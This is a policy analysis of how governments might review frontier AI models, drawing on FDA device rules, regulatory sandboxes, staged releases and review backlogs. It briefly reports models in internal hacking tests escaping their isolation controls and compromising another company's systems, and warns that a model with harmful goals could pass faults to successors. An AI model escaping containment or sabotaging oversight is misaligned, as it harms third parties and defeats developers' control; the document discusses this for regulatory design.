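A plan has three parts. It describes the changes the company intends to make, explains how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner. The testing part would specify which scans the company will use, how it will keep test scans out of the training data, and what share of bleeds the new version must detect.

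If the retrained version passes every test, the company records the results and releases it without a new submission. If it fails any test, the company cannot release it under the plan. A change that the plan does not describe falls under the normal rules, which may require a new review. For example, the company could not use the plan to turn the software into a detector of brain tumours, because that would give the device a new purpose. The company also generally needs the FDA's agreement to change the plan itself.

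Such plans are still fairly uncommon. Most of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices the FDA had listed by mid-2025 had none, partly because the agency had authorised hundreds of them before the 2022 law.

Halden could agree on a similar plan for Kestrel. The plan might allow Halden to train the model to refuse more dangerous requests, improve its answers in less common languages, and change its thinking time by up to a quarter. After each change, Halden would repeat the government's hacking and biology tests. It could release the new version only if no score was more than 2% above the government-reviewed version's. Adding tools, weakening safeguards or publishing the weights would require a new review.

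Halden has to compare each update with the reviewed version. If it compared each update only with the one before, ten updates that each raised a score by 2% would appear as ten small rises, though together they would raise it by 22%. US medical device law has a related safeguard that applies when a competitor wants to show its device is equivalent to an older one. The competitor must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one that the manufacturer later changed under a plan.

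The plan would fail if an update gave Kestrel a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test. Training meant to improve ordinary coding could also make the model better at finding flaws in hospital software, and a general hacking test might not detect this. The maker of the brain-scan software has an easier task. Its product answers one question about one kind of image, so the maker can list most of the possible errors in advance.

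Change plans would suit small corrections and stricter safeguards much better than upgrades, because a plan cannot list in advance everything an upgrade might make possible. A plan could instead limit the amount of extra training, but a small amount of training sometimes produces a large improvement.

### Use inside the company before release

Even a well-defined review may come too late if it happens just before public release, because employees have often been using the model for weeks by then. They may let it write the company's code, run experiments or help train its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model with harmful goals could pass on its faults if the developer used it to build new models or to monitor the company's security.

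Accidents can happen even earlier, during testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in its internal hacking tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. A government review before internal use might not have prevented this, since reviewers would probably run similar tests. They would need to isolate the models at least as well as the developer does.

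American state laws deal with internal use mainly through paperwork. In California, a model counts as deployed only when the developer makes it available for an outsider to use, so the transparency report isn't due until then. But large developers' safety frameworks must cover internal use, and the developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. With main models about 69 days apart, a developer could start using a model and replace it between two summaries.

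In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for more examination of models before internal deployment as well as external. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before both.

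One objection is that internal use has no clear starting date. Researchers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and a rule covering every trial would stop them from working. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively internally" but does not define the phrase. A more practical rule might require review before a model can change the company's software, handle its security or run experiments without supervision. These uses worry Ball and Ramakrishnan most, and a company can record when they begin.

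Workload is a bigger problem, because developers use some models internally that they never release. If they submitted three internal models for each public one, the 48 submissions a year in the staffing example would become 192. At 30 days each, these reviews would occupy almost 16 teams all year, with no spare capacity for busy months. The government could reduce the workload by reviewing only the most capable internal models, or by reusing most of the first review when a model is released to the public.

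Delay would also affect research, including work on safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how the group's proposals might work, has the developer notify the government 45 days before internal use. Evaluators then have 30 days to test the finished model and must give a written reason to get more time. If they find nothing, the developer can go ahead. Under these rules, Halden, which finished Kestrel on 1 March, could use it internally from 31 March if it had given notice by 14 February. The scenario also requires an evaluation before public release. If that took another 30 days, the public would get Kestrel on 30 April at the earliest, about a month later than Halden had planned.

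A government could instead let internal use begin without a review but keep the power to stop it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This approach would delay far fewer models than routine review, but officials could use the power only if somebody told them about the danger.

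### Reviewing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would largely avoid these disputes by regulating companies rather than models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than one based on compute, because the leading companies change less often than their models. Startups would mostly be exempt, and officials could concentrate on the few companies at the frontier.

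Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a covered company might have to report regularly on new capabilities, dangerous behaviour and the tests it had run. It would also report any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an upgrade or a new tool. The requirements would also cover theft protection and employee checks, which are not properties of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between light reporting duties and strict supervision, and say they may disagree with each other about this. Ball later joined the White House science office.

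They compare AI companies to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it goes on sale, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe account risky overnight. An AI model is more like the bank account, because its developer keeps changing the model and the safeguards around it. This is a good reason to supervise the company continuously, but not necessarily to stop testing its products. A well-run company can still release a model with a flaw that its own tests missed, as Halden did.

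A company might split itself into smaller ones to stay below the spending threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious among five to ten American firms. They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models. They accept that their approach would then not be enough, and suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. Under their plan, someone would also still have to judge which decisions are major. That is probably easier than deciding what counts as a new model, but companies would have the same reason to call a large change small.

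The FDA tried a form of developer-level review for medical software. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung, for its Software Precertification pilot. It planned to assess a company's record on matters such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. A company that did well could then release lower-risk software with a shorter review or none, and would monitor how the software performed in use.

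The pilot never tested this idea properly, because existing law still required the FDA to review individual products. In 2018, three Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, questioned whether the agency had the authority to run the pilot. The FDA tried to stay within the law by using its De Novo route, but that covers only new types of device, and it found few suitable products. It ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation. The pilot is weak evidence on whether good companies make safe software, but much stronger evidence that a regulator needs clear legal powers before it replaces product review with company review.

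### Examiners inside the company

Company review also depends on whether officials can check what the company tells them. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The November proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would address this by placing federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

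The examiners would have full access to buildings and models, and would check safeguards during a model's development. Their work would cover national security but not business decisions or the content of a model's answers. Federal agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with stronger safeguards required at each higher level, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous germs. The proposal does not specify how many examiners a company would have or whether they could stop a release.

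*The Frontier Scenario* gives each company a resident team of 10 to 12 people and brings in separate specialists from a national laboratory to test the models. The resident team notices, for instance, when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. Such a team could shorten a pre-release review because it would already know the model, the safeguards and the people responsible for them. It could also see the small updates that never reach an outside reviewer.

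The scenario covers 12 companies, so the government would need 120 to 144 resident examiners. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, they would cost $42 million to $50 million a year, excluding specialist evaluations. That is about three times CAISI's budget for 2026.

Experience in banking and nuclear power suggests that stationing examiners at a company does not ensure that problems are found and fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, although government inspectors had been based at the plant for years. Examiners who work alongside a company's staff may also come to trust them too much. The government can reduce that risk by rotating examiners between companies and leaving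 the main tests to a separate team, as the scenario does. It also has to specify what happens when an examiner reports a problem and the company does nothing.

Of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this approach. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block an unacceptably dangerous release. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues criticise. At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release about eight main models in that time.

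## Regulatory sandboxes as supervised early release

In a regulatory sandbox, officials watch a product while its first customers use it, whereas resident examiners watch a model while it is still inside the company. The regulator picks a firm, agrees with it on a small test, and supervises that test, often relaxing some rules while it lasts. For a frontier model, a sandbox could be a compromise between keeping it inside the company until reviewers finish and releasing it to everyone at once.

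In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator helps decide who gets Kestrel, for how long, and what would end the test. People often use the word "sandbox" for looser arrangements too. Under a waiver, the government exempts Halden from a rule and may never look at Kestrel again. In a pilot, a hospital might try Kestrel for three months to see if it saves nurses time, with no regulator involved. In a staged release, Halden decides for itself to give Kestrel to 50 customers before the rest.

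A sandbox can still include a waiver. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, can waive its rules for a test, license a firm for the test only, give it individual guidance, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. In return, it sets safeguards for each test. Early examples in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* include requiring extra capital, having testers try to break into the firm's systems, and having a human adviser check automated financial advice.

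### One firm's route through the British sandbox

Laka, a start-up, wanted to sell bicycle insurance without a fixed premium. Customers would instead share the cost of each month's claims at the end of the month. The FCA first told Laka informally which of its activities needed a licence, and Laka applied for a restricted one. Laka and the FCA also wrote a test plan. Customers might have faced a huge bill after a bad month, so Laka capped what it could charge them. It later received a full licence and now sells the insurance on a larger scale.

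A firm that applies today waits two to three weeks for a first answer and another eight to 12 weeks for a panel of senior officials to decide, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. An admitted firm then has about four weeks to prepare the test with a case officer. Getting a restricted licence, if the firm needs one, can take another six to 12 months, according to an estimate in an earlier version of the FCA's guidance. The test itself normally lasts about six months. Afterwards the firm sends in a final report and can apply to have the restrictions removed.

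A firm that needs a licence therefore takes roughly 14 to 22 months to get from application to the end of the test. OpenAI and Anthropic would each release at least six main models in that time.

### Results of the British programme

In response to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA (2026) published its sandbox's intake since launch. The sandbox admitted firms in cohorts until 2021, and firms have been able to apply at any time since then.

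| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The recent shares may be somewhat too low, because some applications were still pending and the FCA lists a firm only after its test begins. Still, the programme has admitted only about 200 firms in almost ten years. Applications nearly tripled in the latest year, but admissions did not rise. The FCA's *Theme 4* reports that the most common reasons for refusal were that a firm did not need the support or that its product was not really new.

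The FCA's best-known claim is that sandbox firms get their licences about 40% faster. Its own evaluation, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), reports that this figure covers insurance intermediaries and payment firms, is based on small samples, and leaves out the weeks of help that firms received before they applied for a licence. The FCA's *Deeds not words* put the saving at about three months. Getting into the sandbox now takes about that long, so a firm might gain little time overall. But sandbox firms tend to have more complicated products, which would normally take longer to license.

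The evaluation also found that 76% of the first cohort were still active in Britain about two years later, compared with 57% of the firms the FCA had turned down. This does not show that the sandbox helped them, because the FCA had chosen firms with original products and a workable test plan, which might have survived anyway.

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues tried to avoid this selection problem by following 56 admitted start-ups from 2014 to 2019 and comparing those already in the sandbox with those the FCA would admit later. Since the FCA eventually chose all of them, its preference for better firms could not explain any difference between the groups. On average, a start-up raised money in about 6% of quarters. Entry increased that chance by about three percentage points, or half, and increased the amount raised by about 15%. A second comparison,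 with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

The 15% estimate is less reliable than the finding that firms were more likely to raise money. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the percentage depend partly on the unit of measurement. They report that other statistical methods also showed an effect. A harder problem is that a firm may enter the sandbox just when it is ready to launch, which is also when it would look for investors. Funding had not been rising before entry, but a firm could still have entered the sandbox and started looking for investors at the same time.

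Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the firms themselves. Sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside, but no better after taking part than before, which suggests that the FCA mostly picked good firms. With only 46 sandbox firms in one comparison and 38 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also found that more start-ups entered an industry, and raised more money, after a firm from that industry joined the sandbox. These start-ups may have learned from the firm's test what the regulator would accept.

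Neither study measured whether the sandbox protected customers, and Cornelli and colleagues said it was too early to tell. For AI safety, customer protection matters more than investor interest, and evidence of investor interest does not show that a sandbox protects customers.

### Sandboxes for AI products

The FCA now runs programmes specifically for testing AI. Firms including Barclays and Lloyds began testing AI applications in the second round of one programme in April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026). Another, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms data and computing power for experiments, and accepted 23 of 132 applicants in its first round. The FCA warns in *Supercharged Sandbox* that taking part does not mean it has approved a product.

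Britain's medicines regulator opened its AI Airlock in 2024 for medical software that fits badly into existing rules. It chose five products for a pilot that ended in spring 2025, and seven more that autumn. One pilot product drafts radiology reports, and another answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. The firms still need ordinary certification before they can sell their products. The regulator said its findings would inform a national commission on AI in healthcare, so the Airlock's effect on the rules is indirect.

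Utah's programme has had a clearer effect on the law. Since May 2024 its AI office has been able to sign agreements that relax state rules for a firm for 12 months and can be extended once. It had signed only a few by early 2026, the first with the maker of a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The office's study of mental-health chatbots led to a 2025 law that requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

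In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's sign-off. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software works alone. This is a useful model for widening access in steps, but 250 cases is a small sample. Finding no serious errors among them would give 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below about 1.2% (three divided by 250).

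Texas opened its sandbox on 1 January 2026. Firms can test there for up to 36 months without facing state penalties under the rules Texas has waived for them, and they report every quarter. A firm admitted on the first day could keep testing until the end of 2028, so it is too early to judge the results.

### The European Union's postponed sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but many countries were not ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law extended the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

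Spain and Denmark started early. In April 2025, Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot, and that December it published guidance based on the pilot. Denmark has run an AI sandbox since 2024, mainly on data protection.

A firm in an EU sandbox agrees on a plan with the national authority, which can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce. At the end, the firm gets a report it can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the test. The same protection covers other EU laws if the officials responsible for them helped supervise the test. The firm still has to pay for any damage it causes to others.

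Article 58, which covers how the sandboxes work, requires authorities to answer applicants within three months. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, the Omnibus also delayed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a firm that applies at once may not hear back until early November, only a month before the duties begin.

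National sandboxes are mostly for applications such as hiring software. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of frontier models, and the Omnibus lets it set up its own sandbox. But small and medium-sized companies would have priority, so OpenAI or Anthropic might wait a long time for a place.

### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in September 2025. The bill would let companies request waivers of federal regulations that affect their AI products. Applications would go to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which would pass each one to the agencies that enforce the relevant rules.

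Suppose Halden files a complete application on 1 March. OSTP has until 15 March to forward it. Each agency then has 90 days, until 13 June, to approve or refuse, and can ask for one extension of 30 days. If an agency sends no decision in time, OSTP must presume that the agency does not object and may go ahead. Once OSTP grants the waiver, it has 45 days to give Halden a written agreement. If an agency refuses, Halden can appeal to OSTP, which can overrule the agency within 60 days.

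A waiver would last two years, and OSTP could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The company would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours and tell the public that it is taking part. The bill would not affect acts of Congress, state laws or consumers' right to sue. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which both houses could adopt through a fast-track procedure.

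Supporters argue that many federal rules are out of date. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) gives the example of transport rules that assume a human driver. Cruz also warns that China could overtake the United States and cites medical tools such as software that helps stroke patients. OSTP director Michael Kratsios backed sandboxes at a Senate hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

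The advocacy group Public Citizen replied that companies with unsafe products could get "hall passes" from the rules that protect the public. The screenwriters' union WGA published a joint letter arguing that the bill is about exemption rather than reducing risks before a product reaches the market. Some supporters of sandboxes have also criticized the bill. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) calls for better-designed sandboxes and draws on experience abroad.

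The bill's text mostly supports the letter's point. It does not require a cap on the number of customers, a case officer, or a test with measurable results. A company would have to submit only three regular reports in the first two years. An FCA test lasts about six months, while a company could keep a waiver under this bill for ten years. OSTP would also have unusual power. As Kraus points out, it could apply for a waiver itself, appeal if an agency refused, and then decide its own appeal.

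The bill would do little for frontier developers today, because no federal regulation makes them wait for a review. It could matter much more if Congress passed an approval law and left the details to the Commerce Department, because the waivers would cover regulations that Congress had expressly ordered an agency to write. Halden could then ask to skip the department's testing rules, and OSTP could grant the waiver over the department's objection. OSTP also helped persuade OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so it could exempt one developer while restraining another.

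The bill was still in Cruz's committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*, and will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. In September, a Center for American Progress report by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner called the bill a Trojan horse for deregulation.

### Whether a sandbox could hold a frontier model

Capacity is the most obvious obstacle, but a government could probably run a sandbox for a few dozen models a year if it paid for the staff. The FCA admitted 14 firms in its latest year, compared with the 48 models assumed in the staffing example, but it accepted 49 firms in its two 2017 cohorts. Much of the long wait comes from licensing, which AI developers do not need.

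Getting the right developers to join is harder. Firms volunteer for the FCA's sandbox because they want a licence and a case officer's help. A frontier developer can already release its model in most places without permission, so it would gain little by accepting limits. Careful developers would probably be the most willing to join. Protection from fines, as in the EU, might attract others, but only where the law imposes duties they could be fined for breaking.

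The most serious problem is that harm may spread beyond the test. Laka's cap worked because the people at risk were its own customers, and the FCA could limit their number and their losses. If Kestrel breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the victims are patients who never agreed to take part. Cutting the number of users from a million to 50 makes misuse less likely, but one careless or malicious user could still do great damage.

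A sandbox for a frontier model would have to control who the users are and what they can do, not just how many there are. Developers already do some of this when they release a model in stages.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a staged release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

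Like a sandbox, this arrangement had a small group of vetted users, a defined purpose and a promised report. But Anthropic chose the partners, set the terms and decided when to move on. In the FCA's sandbox, the regulator has a say in all three.

The preview also showed how hard it is to keep access limited. Within about two weeks, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems. Each added organisation brings its own employees and suppliers, any of whom could give access to someone else.

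The preview was also a poor test of Fable 5's public release two months later. That release depended on safeguards against misuse, and the preview partners had used a different model to defend their own software. A vetted group might have found the Amazon bypass before launch if Anthropic had asked it to attack Fable's safeguards.

Even a well-designed stage cannot rule out rare problems. Suppose 50 organisations use Kestrel for 1,000 sessions each and nothing goes seriously wrong. By the same rule as for Utah's prescriptions, the rate of serious failures is then probably below one in about 17,000 sessions. But 100 million public sessions could still include 6,000 serious failures. The public would also include people who want to cause harm, whom the vetting had kept out.

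### Supervising the stages

A government could turn a staged release into a supervised one without building a full sandbox. The June 2026 order already provides for a stage with "trusted partners", though it doesn't set its length. Before the stage began, officials and the developer could agree on the users, the records the developer must keep, the findings that would stop the test, and its end date.

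Suppose Halden gives Kestrel to 40 organisations on 1 April, including several makers of hospital software. One of these companies connects Kestrel to a copy of its own system and finds that the model can break in. Government testers might have missed this because they had no such copy. Halden reports the finding within 72 hours, the deadline the SANDBOX Act would set for reporting actual harm. Officials extend the stage by two weeks while the companies repair their software and Halden adds a safeguard. They also ask a few of the 40 organisations to attack that safeguard before the public gets the model.

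The arrangement disadvantages everyone outside the group. Cornelli and colleagues cite a complaint that financial sandboxes favour the start-ups they admit over other start-ups. Early access to a frontier model could give a much bigger advantage, since a bank or software company that had it for two months could develop new products as well as find flaws. Officials could limit this advantage by publishing the criteria for joining, allowing partners to use the model only for testing and defence, and keeping the early-access stage short.

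## Whether queues push products into lower risk classes

A long queue for strict review could push products into lower risk classes in three ways. Firms may choose a lower class, reviewers under pressure may accept a lower estimate of the hazard, and lawmakers or regulators may move a whole category of products to a lower class to clear the backlog.

The evidence would differ depending on who moved products into a lower risk class. If firms were reacting to the queue, borderline products would move to the lighter track when waits for strict review grew, and move back when they shrank. If reviewers were reacting to it, they would give similar products lower risk ratings in busy years than in quiet ones. An agency or legislature that lowers the risk class of a whole category may state its reason in its own documents.

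A queue can also lead to a sensible decision, since a regulator short of staff may exempt a product that never needed review. Moving a product to a lower class is justified if evidence about its risk supports the change, even if the queue prompted it. If the product is as dangerous as before and only the workload has changed, it has been underclassified. The best check is to compare its later harm per use with that of similar products that stayed in the stricter class.

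### Mergers below the notification threshold

American merger law shows how firms behave when lighter review becomes available. Companies must notify the government of a merger only if it exceeds a certain size. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) links this threshold to the antitrust agencies' limited resources and notes that the vast majority of deals now escape review. The minimum rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. A company could then buy a $40 million rival without telling the government in advance.

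Wollmann (2019) found in *Stealth Consolidation* that antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Effectively all of the rise came from firms reacting to the lighter scrutiny.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study did not show any harm to competition. The objection is fair, because two small rivals can merge without raising prices. Wollmann later found harm in one industry, American dialysis clinics, where exempt mergers concentrated local markets and made care worse, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis may be an extreme case, since patients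 need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it.

The merging firms were avoiding the chance that officials would object, not a queue, since notification normally added only 30 days. The study therefore shows that firms take advantage of a lighter track, but it doesn't show that longer waits would make more of them do so.

Firms often have reasons to prefer the lighter track even when there is no backlog. In fiscal 2009, the FDA's standard fee for reviewing a medical device was $200,725 for full premarket approval and $3,693 for a 510(k), the lighter route, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009). To isolate the effect of queues, a study would have to compare firms' choices before and after a change in waiting times alone.

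### Chemical reviewers and the 90-day limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 90 days to review each new chemical before companies may make or import it. Until 2016, a chemical counted as approved if the EPA did not respond in that time, and staff fully assessed only about 20% of submissions. A law passed that year required a full assessment and a finding on every new chemical within the same 90 days. If the number of submissions stayed the same, the staff had about five times as many full assessments to do, with no additional employees or contractors.

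The EPA's existing backlog grew, and managers later told the agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog, that 90 days was not enough. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) describes intense pressure from political appointees to clear the backlog. One witness described the pressure as "pushing us like animals in a farm". It fell mostly on the scientists who assessed risks to human health, because their part took longest and caused the most disagreement.

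These scientists often had little or no test data on a new chemical, so they used studies of an existing chemical with a similar structure. The division had no written guidance on which chemical to choose, so two competent scientists could reach different conclusions about the same submission.

Milder findings saved time, because a company that disputed an assessment could keep sending new information, and the staff had to consider all of it. An average case went through two or three such rounds. One witness testified that assessments finished sooner if they identified fewer hazards. Scientists who did not argue with their managers' edits also finished faster.

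In one case, an assessor concluded that a new chemical could harm reproduction, based on a study of a substance that the body makes from the chemical. A study of a similar chemical was available, but the animals in it received their doses in peanut oil, which the assessor thought could hide some of the harm. In January 2020 a senior manager called the draft "disappointing" and suspected the assessor of choosing the more alarming study on purpose. The company objected too. That August, the office's science adviser told the company that the agency would remove the reproductive hazard. The final assessment, in February 2021, used the peanut-oil study.

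This account does not show who was right about the chemical. The managers thought a group of assessors was far too cautious, and one manager complained that the assessors were "trying to indict every chemical". The managers did not always get their way. In June 2020 another assessor warned that a proposed change would fail to protect unborn children, and staff and managers agreed at a meeting, according to a second report by the EPA Office of Inspector General. The science adviser still suggested using the episode to "build the record" of that assessor's performance.

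Four of the scientists complained to the inspector general in 2021, with help from the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), and a fifth also complained. They alleged retaliation and interference with their science. According to PEER's *Report Faults US EPA Review of New Chemicals*, they said the agency had improperly changed assessments to make new chemicals look less risky.

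In reports published in September 2024, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that managers had retaliated against three of the five scientists for their scientific opinions, and that in one case this also broke the law protecting whistleblowers. The retaliation included poor performance ratings, a withheld award and a transfer out of the new-chemicals work. The inspector general rejected some other claims, including one about a temporary post that went to other candidates. Supervisors told investigators that they had judged the scientists on meeting deadlines, and one said staff were expected to compromise to finish assessments.

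The EPA replied that there had been intense pressure to approve chemicals faster, according to MedPage Today's *EPA Scientists Say They Were Pressured to Downplay Health Harms From Chemicals*. A new administration was running the agency by then and had reason to blame the old one, but the managers' testimony supports the EPA's explanation.

The backlog continued after the investigation ended. In May 2025 the EPA said that more than 500 new chemicals had been under review for longer than the law allows, and that it would move staff from other parts of the agency to work on them. The inspector general's summary, last updated in July 2026, still lists the same findings on retaliation.

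The case shows convincingly that a backlog can lead to pressure on the most cautious reviewers. It is weaker evidence that chemicals were rated too low, because the retaliation reports were not meant to settle the scientific disputes. Outside toxicologists could test this by reassessing a sample of chemicals without knowing the EPA's conclusions. If they found more missed hazards in the cases staff had rushed to clear than in the others, the backlog would be the likely cause.

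### Patent grants and the backlog

The US patent office handles hundreds of thousands of applications a year, so patents provide better statistics on how a backlog affects decisions. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, whose work on examiners' time is discussed above, have also studied the office's finances and backlog.

*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) examines how fees affect the patent office's decisions. The office collects some of its fees only if it grants a patent, so it loses money each time it refuses one. After Congress made the office depend on fees in 1991, its grants shifted towards the kinds of patent that bring in the most revenue. Fees therefore give the office a reason to be lenient even without a queue.

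The backlog also gives the patent office an incentive to grant applications. Applicants can refile after a refusal as many times as they like, so a refusal may put the same invention back in the queue, while a grant removes it for good. In *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), Frakes and Wasserman tested whether this affects decisions, using data on millions of applications between 1983 and 2010. They found that the office approved more applications when its backlog was large, according to Techdirt's *Shocked, Shocked To Learn The Patent Office Is Structurally Designed To Approve*.

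The higher grant rate in those years could reflect better applications rather than mistakes, but Frakes and Wasserman made that explanation less likely by comparing different groups of applications as well as different years. In a later proposal, they recommended charging more for examination and nothing for the grant, limiting repeat applications, and giving examiners more time, according to The Hamilton Project (2023).

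Patent examiners grant or refuse patents; they don't assign products to risk classes. But AI reviewers would have a similar incentive to give low risk ratings if developers could keep disputing a high rating and a low one ended the review.

### High-risk devices that stayed on the lighter route

When Congress set up the three classes of medical device in 1976, it intended every class III device, the riskiest kind, to go through full premarket approval. But new versions of types already on sale could use the 510(k) route until the FDA issued a regulation for each type, either requiring full approval or moving the type to a lower class.

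The FDA had still not issued many of these regulations by the late 1980s. In 1990 Congress told it to decide by December 1995 which device types should stay in class III, and then to set a schedule for requiring full approval of those. The FDA published a plan in 1994 with no completion dates.

GAO found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through the 510(k) route and approved 170 original applications through the full route. The 228 submissions covered 24 types of device, including certain hip joints, screws for spinal surgery and automated defibrillators. The FDA's database listed two-thirds of these submissions as implantable, life-sustaining or posing a significant risk, compared with a quarter of the class II devices it cleared. Thirty-nine of the submissions were for types of device that the agency had described in 1994 as an unreasonably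 high risk to public health.

The reviews were more than a formality, since the FDA cleared only 67% of the class III submissions on this route, compared with about 90% for the lower classes. But most devices on this route still needed no clinical trial.

One resulting failure was a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2005. The company recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. A clinical trial before sale might have revealed the problem, though a short one could have missed it.

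When GAO asked when the FDA would finish the regulations, officials gave no date and said they would act as resources and priorities permitted. The difference in review costs makes that explanation plausible. In fiscal 2005, the FDA spent an average of about $18,200 on a 510(k) review and $870,000 on a full review. At those rates, full reviews of all 342 class III submissions that went through the 510(k) process would have cost about $298 million instead of $6 million. The actual total would have been lower because fewer companies would have applied.

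Still, a shortage of reviewers is only part of the explanation. Writing the regulations would have taken a small fraction of that money, yet the FDA let the work wait for decades. It may have thought many of the devices safe enough, and it moved four of the 24 types to class II. According to GAO, the agency aimed to finish by mid-2015, missed that goal, and completed the last regulation in December 2019, 43 years after the original law.

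The link to workload is clearer in the FDA's 1996 decision to exempt a group of class II devices from 510(k) review. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) describes this as part of a plan to free reviewers for riskier submissions. The FDA made the change because reviewers were short of time, but it chose the devices based on evidence about risk, using a scoring system that weighed reported deaths and injuries against expected use and health benefits.

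### Medical software in Europe

The European Union may soon move a category of medical devices to a lower risk class while its reviewers are still overloaded. EU law sorts medical devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), with class I the lowest risk. Manufacturers can usually put a class I device on the market without an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. A backlog at these bodies forced the EU to extend its deadlines in 2023. Almost no medical software qualifies for class I under Rule 11 of the 2017 regulation, according to Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm. Most apps that help patients manage their own condition therefore need an outside assessment.

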